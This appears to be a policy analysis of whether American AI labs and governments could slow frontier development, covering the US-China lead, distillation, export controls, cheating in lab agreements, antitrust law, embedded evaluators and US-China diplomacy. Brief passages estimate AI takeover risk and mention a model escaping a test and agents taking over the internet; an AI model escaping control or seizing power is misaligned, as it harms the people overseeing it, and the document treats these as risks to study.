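| Hindustan Times | Public tests, before June 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Hindustan Times | Private tests, before June 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
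| The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 in US government tests | 8 months |
| NDTV | Open-weight models in a British government study | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Barry | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai | 6 to 7 months |

Stanford University's AI Index based its much-quoted finding that the US-China gap has "effectively closed" on scores, not time. The best American model was only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), but a small difference in scores can still take months to make up. Rankings also change quickly. Associated Press' *China Closes the Technology Gap With the US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 was third on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by mid-September.

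Release dates probably understate the American lead, because American labs often keep their best models to themselves for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead for this reason.

All these estimates describe past gaps. A government considering a halt would also want to know how long China would need to match today's best American model, which could take longer if that model is a large advance on earlier ones. In July scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a likely range of about 9 to 14 months. Fable 5.2 has since advanced the frontier. If Moonshot's models keep improving at the pace scaling01 measured, about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, they would match Fable 5.2 around November 2027, a year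 after its release. But that pace includes whatever help Chinese labs have been getting from American models.

### How American progress reaches China

Much of that help comes from distillation, in which a developer puts questions to one model and trains another on its answers. Developers often do this legitimately, such as to make smaller versions of their own models, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Chinese labs have also done it without permission. LawAI says Anthropic reported in February that three of them had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, in the Hindustan Times, says that by September Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months. China denies extracting capabilities from American models.

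Distillation can help a great deal. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. It is harder to tell how much distillation helps a model already near the frontier.

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has made the most careful attempt to measure America's lead over China in AI. It estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which would normally put them about 13 months ahead, but that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months. Each doubling of compute gives roughly the same gain in capability, so distillation helps Chinese labs about as much as quadrupling their compute would.

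This estimate relies on little evidence, mainly DeepSeek's own experiments. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both use it, so their agreement adds little support. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

Methods also spread when researchers change jobs or gossip, and sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough for others to reproduce it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Labs that wait can also buy training data and practice tasks for a fraction of what the leaders paid.

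Theft could transfer far more at once. In April, an unauthorized group used Mythos Preview through a contractor's login on the day Anthropic announced it, though the group is not known to have taken the model's weights. The AI Futures Project thinks American labs are far from able to keep out a determined government, so if they raced to build a stronger model, China might soon steal it. On this view, the United States could end up with a larger lead by slowing down while it improved security.

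The main argument against Chinese dependence on American models is that Chinese labs copy them because it is cheap, not because they have to. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big gains come from later reinforcement learning. China has plenty of experts who could write the starting data instead. Beren's view is informed by working at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models. If Beren is right, Chinese labs could replace much of what they copy during a long American slowdown. But reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, which they lack.

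According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July to stop distilling other companies' models, because copying could close the gap but would hardly let ByteDance get ahead. Zhang also acknowledged that stopping was causing the company to fall behind, which is unusually direct evidence that copying matters.

Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to force the same choice on everyone else. This autumn they strengthened their defences against distillation. Anthropic reports early signs that distillers are collecting 90–99% less data, but it expects people to find ways around the defences. Resellers already offer Chinese customers access to Claude through other countries, and anyone using Claude to write software can still see the code it writes and most of the steps it takes.

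### Chips and open weights

How fast China could go on its own depends largely on chips. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and American chips will still provide about two-thirds of China's total by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, including more than a million gaming and design cards this year that fall just under the export limits. They smuggle others and rent most of the rest in foreign data centres.

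Export controls seem to work where governments enforce them. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. This autumn the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has delayed releases as a result, and that the American lead could grow to nine months. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies.

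Anthropic argued in May that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes in export controls and stopping large-scale distillation. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of ignoring evidence against its views on China. Anthropic would also gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors. Still, the upper end of its range is almost twice the lead the Institute for Progress would expect from compute alone, so Anthropic probably assumes that the American advantage will grow.

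A slowdown in one country can do only so much to keep hacking tools from criminals, because they might be able to download an open-weight Chinese model of similar ability six or seven months later. Chinese labs can also learn from American open-weight models, and banning their accounts can't prevent this. But openness helps the United States too, because its labs can study Chinese methods for using compute efficiently.

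### How long the lead would last

A simple formula shows why dependence matters so much. The numbers below are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose the United States is L months ahead and both countries are advancing at the same speed. The United States then cuts its pace to a fraction s of full speed. If a share c of Chinese progress depends on the American frontier, that share slows down too, and China's pace falls to (1 − c) + cs. China catches up at the difference between the two speeds:

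(1 − c) + cs − s = (1 − c)(1 − s)

The lead therefore lasts

L / ((1 − c)(1 − s)) months.

If the United States led China by nine months and then cut its pace by half, China would catch up in 18 months, assuming none of its progress depended on the United States. If half of its progress did, catching up would take 36 months.

| Lead at the start | US pace halved, c = 0 | US pace halved, c = 0.5 | US stops, c = 0 | US stops, c = 0.5 |
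|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 9 months | 18 months | 36 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 12 months | 24 months |

A gentler slowdown makes the lead last longer, but the total delay is the same. After 36 months at half speed, the United States would be 18 months behind its original schedule. It would fall equally far behind by stopping completely until China caught up. The longest it can delay without falling behind China is L / (1 − c), where L is its lead and c is the degree to which China's progress depends on American progress. With Amodei's lead of six to twelve months, the limit is six to twelve months if c = 0 and one to two years if c = 0.5. A slowdown by the United States alone could therefore provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants only if China depends heavily on American progress.

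The AI Futures Project's own estimate is near the low end of that range. The project puts the lead in raw capability at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. In the formula, a six-month lead that lasts a year implies that c is 0.5.

Blocking distillation would increase the American lead (L) but reduce the share of Chinese progress that depends on American models (c), so it might not allow any extra delay. By the Institute for Progress's figures, a 6.5-month lead with half of Chinese progress dependent on American models allows 13 months of delay. If American labs ended distillation and their lead grew to 13 months, they could still delay for 13 months. But the United States would no longer have to count on Chinese labs continuing to copy.

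The formula also treats China as slowing down at once, but Chinese labs could keep learning from the better American models already on sale, losing that help only as they caught up. They would therefore close much of the gap sooner than the formula suggests, though they might struggle to overtake American labs. According to ChinaTalk, if American labs kept advancing but held new models back for longer, Chinese labs would have less to learn from, so the real gap might stay the same or even widen.

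Another simplification is to assume that a slowdown cuts the American pace by a constant fraction. A limit on compute might instead cause a one-time delay. If 16 times as much compute is worth 13 months, halving the compute American labs use for development would set them back about three months, after which they could advance at their old pace as long as their compute kept growing. The real delay would be longer because they would also run fewer of the experiments that lead to better methods.

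The formula also leaves out recursive self-improvement, which could make a month's lead worth much more. It can't be used to predict how China would respond. The Chinese government might spend more to take the lead, or it might slow down too, with or without the kind of agreement a later section discusses.

### What the extra time might be worth

The AI Futures Project guesses that a ceiling on risk could cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. It offers this only as an example and says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will improve and how hard it will be to align. The 40% assumes an average risk of roughly 1% a month at each of three companies. If the risks were independent, they would add up to 1 − 0.99⁵¹, or about 40%, over 17 months.

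Small errors in the monthly risk figure change the total a lot. At 0.5% a month the total would be about 23%, and at 2% it would be about 64%. Nobody has shown that assessors could tell a 0.5% monthly risk from a 2% one. The AI Futures Project points out that METR's existing risk report on the labs, one of the closest models for such assessments, gives no numerical estimates of risk. The companies' risks are also unlikely to be independent, because their methods are similar. If all three would fail together or not at all, a 1% monthly risk would total only about 16% over 17 months.

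If a slowdown stretched the most dangerous period from 18 months to 30 and each company still ran a 1% risk every month, the total risk would rise from 40% to about 60%. Keeping it at 40% would require a monthly risk of under 0.6% per company. A slowdown therefore helps only if researchers use the time to make each month a good deal safer. The calculation also omits Chinese labs, which would be closer to the frontier by then and wouldn't be bound by an American limit.

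### How large a lead is enough

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the AI governance researcher Qian describes a visit to Washington where several people argued that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down comfortably. None could say how far ahead would be enough. Qian worries that getting ahead first will become a permanent reason not to regulate, because people keep finding new Chinese advantages to fear. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but the extra power is little use for AI without enough advanced chips. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025.

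China may not be trying to overtake the United States. Chan testified to a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through the economy rather than to build AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes the Chinese strategy as following fast and accepting a lag. But officials who accept second place while they are short of chips might aim for first if the United States slowed down.

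The United States could also speed up again if China came too close, as the AI Futures Project suggests. It would need to decide in advance how much of its lead to keep. In the example with a nine-month lead, a halved pace and c = 0.5, a government that wanted to stay three months ahead could slow down for 24 months rather than 36. It would probably need a margin of more than three months, because current estimates of the lead differ by several months and a lab that had cut back would take time to return to full speed.

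## Whether rival labs can agree to slow down

The American labs could agree among themselves to slow down without waiting for Congress or the president. But each would have to trust the others not to cheat, and a court might find the agreement illegal. So far the labs have shared safety information and let in outside evaluators, but no two are known to have agreed to limit their pace.

### When cheating pays

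Labs face the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can punish the other later. Suppose two labs choose every month whether to race or slow down. In any month, a lab gets T if it races while the other slows, R if both slow, and P if both race, where T > R > P. Both labs have agreed to slow down, and each has warned that if it catches the other racing, it will race every month from then on.

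A lab that cheats gets T for k months, until the other finds out, and P in every month after that. A lab that keeps the agreement gets R every month. Let d be the weight a lab puts on the next month relative to this one. Keeping the agreement is then worth R/(1 − d) in total, and cheating is worth

[T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d).

Neither lab gains by cheating as long as

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Suppose a lab's monthly payoff is 5 while it cheats undetected, 4 while both labs keep the agreement, and 2 after the agreement collapses, and that the lab values each month's payoff 20% less than the previous month's. Keeping the agreement is then worth 20 in total. Cheating is worth 18.9 if the other lab notices after four months and 20.1 if it notices after five, so the agreement holds in the first case but not in the second.

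These numbers are only an illustration, but changing them shows what makes an agreement fragile.

| Change to the example | d^k must be at least | Longest detection delay that works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 4 months |
| Secret racing gains more (T = 8) | 0.67 | 1 month |
| A slowdown is worth less to a lab that is behind (R = 3) | 0.67 | 1 month |
| Labs care less about the future (d = 0.5) | 0.33 | 1 month |
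| A race is more dangerous for everyone (P = 0) | 0.20 | 7 months |

Recursive self-improvement would probably raise T, the payoff from racing while others slow down, since a few months of secret racing might give a lab a lead that nobody could close. Its rivals' threat to race permanently in response would then not deter it, because they could no longer catch up. But labs that sincerely believe a race could kill everyone have a low P, the payoff when all labs race, so they can tolerate slower detection of cheating.

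The formula assumes that nobody makes a false accusation. If an auditor mistook safety research for forbidden work even once, both labs would race forever. They could agree on a milder punishment, such as six months of racing, but that would deter cheating less.

### More labs, and what they know about each other

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a single AI race in which the teams have no agreement. Each team decides how many precautions to give up to finish sooner. The first to finish wins, but the fewer precautions it took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. They found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. Hostility between teams can also increase it, as can, more surprisingly, knowledge of how capable each team is.

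This example assumes that skill varies between teams by as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution, and that each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If two teams know nobody's skill, not even their own, the model gives a 50% chance of disaster. If they know everyone's skill, the average chance rises to 67%, because teams that know they are close in skill take fewer precautions. With five teams, the chance is 80% without this knowledge and averages 83% with it.

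This suggests telling rivals only whether a lab has kept to a limit, not how good its unreleased AI systems are. It isn't a reason for labs to avoid checking on each other, because the model doesn't include an agreement they could check.

People disagree about how many labs an agreement would have to include. Sacks calls Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly, but in March another White House official, Ryan Baasch, counted "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). If each lab independently had a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them would keep it is 81% with two labs but only 59% with five.

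### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. A court would first ask whether the labs had agreed to anything. A lab that slows down on its own has made no agreement, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that competitors who merely behave alike have not necessarily made one either.

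If there was an agreement, the court would decide which legal standard to apply. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for them. Agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output usually belong to this group. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that a joint pause could count as a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing to develop and sell less than they otherwise would.

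Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerously cheap work. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good, so an industry could not argue that competition was too dangerous for its customers.

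If labs agreed to pause together, the Justice Department could bring criminal antitrust charges, and state attorneys general and customers could sue. Customers who won would receive three times their losses. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead argues that a lab's lawyers might advise against a joint pause even if it would probably survive in court, because the case could take years. To prevent cheating, the labs would also need firm commitments, notice of dangerous results, inspections and penalties, all of which would help a plaintiff prove that they had an agreement.

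Some antitrust lawyers are more optimistic. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs hurt their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have announced joint work on safety procedures and let slower releases follow. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, similarly distinguishes a joint promise to slow down from joint safety research in which each lab sets its own schedule. Such research is much safer legally, but it may not slow anyone down.

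Joint safety standards could expose labs to fines. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Labs that adopt a common standard would therefore be wise to leave each lab free to exceed it.

### The request for a waiver

In September Amodei wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In a post reproduced by Townhall, Sacks accused the labs of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and told them that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But antitrust law treats that kind of agreement most harshly, and Sacks cannot stop customers or states from suing.

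Five days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent in a federal court in California. Their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also argue that Amodei's mention of a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk. The plaintiffs say the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026). They don't claim that the safety fears are fake.

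The plaintiffs will have to show that the labs agreed to a slower pace, not just that they wanted one. Their best evidence may be two statements from OpenAI. Altman said on 14 September that the company would not wait for an exemption before addressing safety, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. But the companies could work together on safety without agreeing on a pace, and all three released new models that autumn.

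Antitrust officials have shown little interest in exempting AI labs from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He suspects they want to keep out new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves room for safety work and offered to meet with any lab that is worried, Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports. Jonathan Kanter, who held the same job under Biden, agrees that legitimate safety work needs no exemption.

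*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to letting a small group of companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". This suspicion is reasonable, because even if there were no danger, two leading labs could profit from an exemption by spending less on research while their customers had nowhere better to go. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, so the request is now harder to describe as narrow.

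Critics who say existing law is enough have not shown that it would protect an agreement between labs on the pace of scaling. They mostly discuss information sharing, which few people think is illegal.

### What an exemption or guidance could cover

Congress has made it easier for competitors to do research together. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must judge joint research by the rule of reason, and damages against companies that register a project are limited to actual losses. The Act would probably cover labs that designed safety tests together or exchanged research results. But it doesn't cover agreements to restrict what each company sells, so a joint pause would probably get no protection.

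In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead suggests amending the act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, as long as the process is transparent, time-limited and open to review. These conditions would answer part of the critics' objection, since a permanent cartel could not meet them.

A narrower exemption could follow the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which let companies warn each other about hacking threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar rule for dangers from frontier models. The draft would protect a lab that told rivals about a model escaping from a test, but probably not an agreement among labs to stop training.

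Agencies could act faster than Congress. In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they have since asked the public about a replacement. Labs can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance of this kind. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

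However, guidance covers only what the agencies themselves will do. A judge might find it persuasive, but it would not stop a suit like the one in California, and the next administration could withdraw it. A law requiring labs to slow down would remove the antitrust problem that an agreement among them raises, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors.

### The 2023 plan for a coordinated pause

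In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI propose a way for AI developers to pause together. Developers would test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, halt work on similar models and withhold related research. Other developers would then do the same, and all would resume only after someone had analysed the danger and the right precautions were in place.

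Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use. They can't do this once anyone can download the weights, so participants would have to keep their frontier models closed. Alaga and Schuett want pauses to be rare. But they don't say how dangerous a model must be to trigger one, or how similar another model must be for its developer to pause too, so labs could argue about both for months.

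They describe four versions, and Felstead has assessed the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to test their models, notify each other and pause | High, because a court could treat it as a limit on output |
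| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with one auditor, who tells them all when a model fails | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops its rivals |
| Legal requirement | A law makes developers test and pause | None |

OpenAI's Astra would have been a good test of the scheme. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking ability, and it slowed down alone. Under the scheme, Anthropic and Google would have had to consider whether their own models were similar enough to Astra to warrant a pause.

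The scheme would also affect leaders and followers differently. The leading lab will usually be the first to reach a dangerous capability, and if every lab then paused, the leader would stay ahead. A follower whose own models had passed every test might well refuse to pause. But if only the leader paused, it would have a reason to test less carefully.

### What the labs have agreed so far

The labs' oldest joint body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined later. It funds safety research, and in March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information, though it has published few details of how this works. It has no known power to limit what its members train.

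In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models for signs of misalignment. They tested only models already on sale, so neither company could have learned about problems in a model the other was about to release.

OpenAI's charter goes further, promising that if a careful project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The charter suggests this might apply when the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. But OpenAI doesn't define which projects qualify, so it could easily decide that no rival was careful enough. Felstead points out that stopping would be legal, but helping would require an agreement with the competitor.

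Anthropic made a more practical offer in June 2026, when it said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to Felstead, it wanted several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and a way for each to check the others. The labs would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who judges. Saying it "expected" to do this commits the company to little, but the repeated game would predict such an offer from a lab that prefers a joint slowdown to a race and doesn't want to stop alone.

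Within hours, rival executives endorsed different parts of Amodei's September essay. Altman agreed on pacing and on evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", which does not commit him to any policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) says that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported "variations" on the proposal. They have therefore agreed that the frontier should move more slowly, but they have not agreed on how much more slowly.

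Hassabis favours a standards body. This may be the easiest kind of coordination to defend in court, because the 1993 research law, as amended in 2004, requires judges to apply the rule of reason to organisations that develop standards. Such a body could agree on how to test a model for dangerous behaviour, but if it also decided when members could train their next models, it would again look like competitors limiting their output.

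### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei argues that voluntary coordination will work better if labs have permanent embedded evaluators. In the repeated game, the evaluators would shorten k, the delay before a violation is detected. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), so they might notice a forbidden training run within days.

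In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access close to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

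There is no joint slowdown yet for these evaluators to verify. Each lab can show that it keeps its own promises, but those promises differ. Neither arrangement is known to let evaluators stop a training run or warn a competitor directly. The labs invited the evaluators and could presumably decline to renew the arrangements.

The public waited more than three months for METR's findings about the model that Anthropic finished training in July, which is close to the four-month limit in the example above. If OpenAI delayed a report by another two months, a rival that relied on published reports would learn of cheating too late. Evaluators would therefore need permission to report a breach immediately, even if the full explanation came later.

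METR already works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could become the mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett described. It could tell each company whether the other had kept an agreed limit, without revealing how either trains its models. That would avoid much of the danger that Armstrong and his colleagues found in knowing a rival's capabilities, and it would reveal fewer of the commercial secrets that antitrust officials worry about rivals sharing. But Sacks, like other critics, considers METR too close to Anthropic, and OpenAI might eventually raise the same objection. To reduce this problem, the companies could require a second evaluator, chosen by OpenAI, to confirm any finding against either of them.

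### Who might stay outside

**Google's** absence would matter most. If Amodei is right about how close the American labs are, Google could overtake Anthropic and OpenAI within months of their stopping. It can also fund a race from its advertising profits. But Google could plausibly join, since Hassabis supported the call to slow down and the company was already working with the other two on safety. Its safety framework already takes account of what other developers do, so it might do more as part of a group than alone.

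**Meta** is less likely to join. According to Clubic, Zuckerberg answered the call for a slowdown by arguing that labs already have a strong reason to fix their models, because consumers will not buy a dangerous product. He also distinguished refusing to sell faster cars until they are safe from giving up on building better ones. This suggests Meta might accept common safety tests for releases but not a limit on training. It also has less to gain from a slowdown that would keep it behind, as in the example where R falls to 3.

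**xAI** is hard to predict. In March 2023, Musk both signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models and founded xAI, so his support this September is weak evidence of what the company would do. xAI is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, and it recently raised $20 billion to expand its infrastructure faster. An agreement that included xAI would need inspections from the start.

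An agreement among American labs would not bind Chinese developers, who could undermine it by continuing to scale until they caught up. Their open-weight models also conflict with any plan that depends on withdrawing dangerous models, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. But American labs can test each new open-weight model on the day it comes out, so they would have some warning if their lead was shrinking. They would still know little about models that Chinese labs had trained but not released.

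## Whether rival governments can agree, and how this compares with labs

An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could bind developers that an agreement among American labs would not cover. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI in September 2026, but so far they have discussed accidents, testing and weapons rather than how fast their labs should advance.

### China's answer to the slowdown call

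China's foreign ministry criticised Amodei's first pacing essay two days after he published it. Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and saw it as a veiled attempt to contain China.

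Amodei had given Beijing reason to distrust his slowdown plan. He wanted China's cooperation on pacing, but he also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world. He urged Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. To China, this looks like a plan to weaken it first and then ask it to accept limits. Still, export controls might eventually help to produce a deal, because access to chips is one of the few things the United States could offer in return for inspections.

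Beijing has its own proposals. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI could become a public good for all humanity and called for a global framework of rules and standards, according to Bishop's *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"* (2025). That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* reports that China's top diplomat has since said Beijing is speeding up its creation. China wants this work done under the United Nations and emphasises fair access for developing countries, according to Khaama Press' *China warns against AI "fearmongering," says rivalry threatens global AI governance*.

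These proposals are mainly about who gets AI and who writes the rules, not about limiting training. A country that is behind and short of chips clearly benefits if the technology is shared. A freeze has a less certain appeal, because it would stop the leader from pulling further ahead but would also keep the trailing country in second place permanently.

### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November.

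China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that negotiators discussed AI during trade talks just before the Washington summit. At the summit, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But Trump also told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and saw no reason to share anything with a country so far behind. If he is right about the lead, the United States has more room to slow down than most researchers think.

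Bessent said in November that each government would use the channel to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from Russian state media. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the US government had attacked it, and a quick call through the channel could correct that dangerous misunderstanding.

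However, such channels tend to fail when relations are worst. In August 2022 Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to reopen it but made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the US and China to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said there that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, and that this would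 not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military agreement will work. Compliance would be hard to check, because an outsider cannot tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation. The agreement also doesn't limit what AI either country can train.

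### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, from the United States this month. Burnham wants its leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles:

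- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month. It has told Burnham that current safety methods have significant limitations and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. None of the four principles limits capability, although that warning sounds like an argument for doing so. The principles are roughly similar to the risk assessments, testing and evaluators in Amodei's proposed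 law, but they leave out the speed limit and the capability thresholds.

The compact may also come too late. In September Amodei warned that a group of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, and the Manchester summit is more than fourteen months after that. Burnham accepts that the world must act before the summit.

Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, according to a Politico report summarised by the Greek news site Enikos. The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, which writes standards and reviews whether countries follow them but cannot enforce them. A similar body could spread good testing and incident reporting fairly well, but it would be much less useful for restraining a government that thought it was about to win a race.

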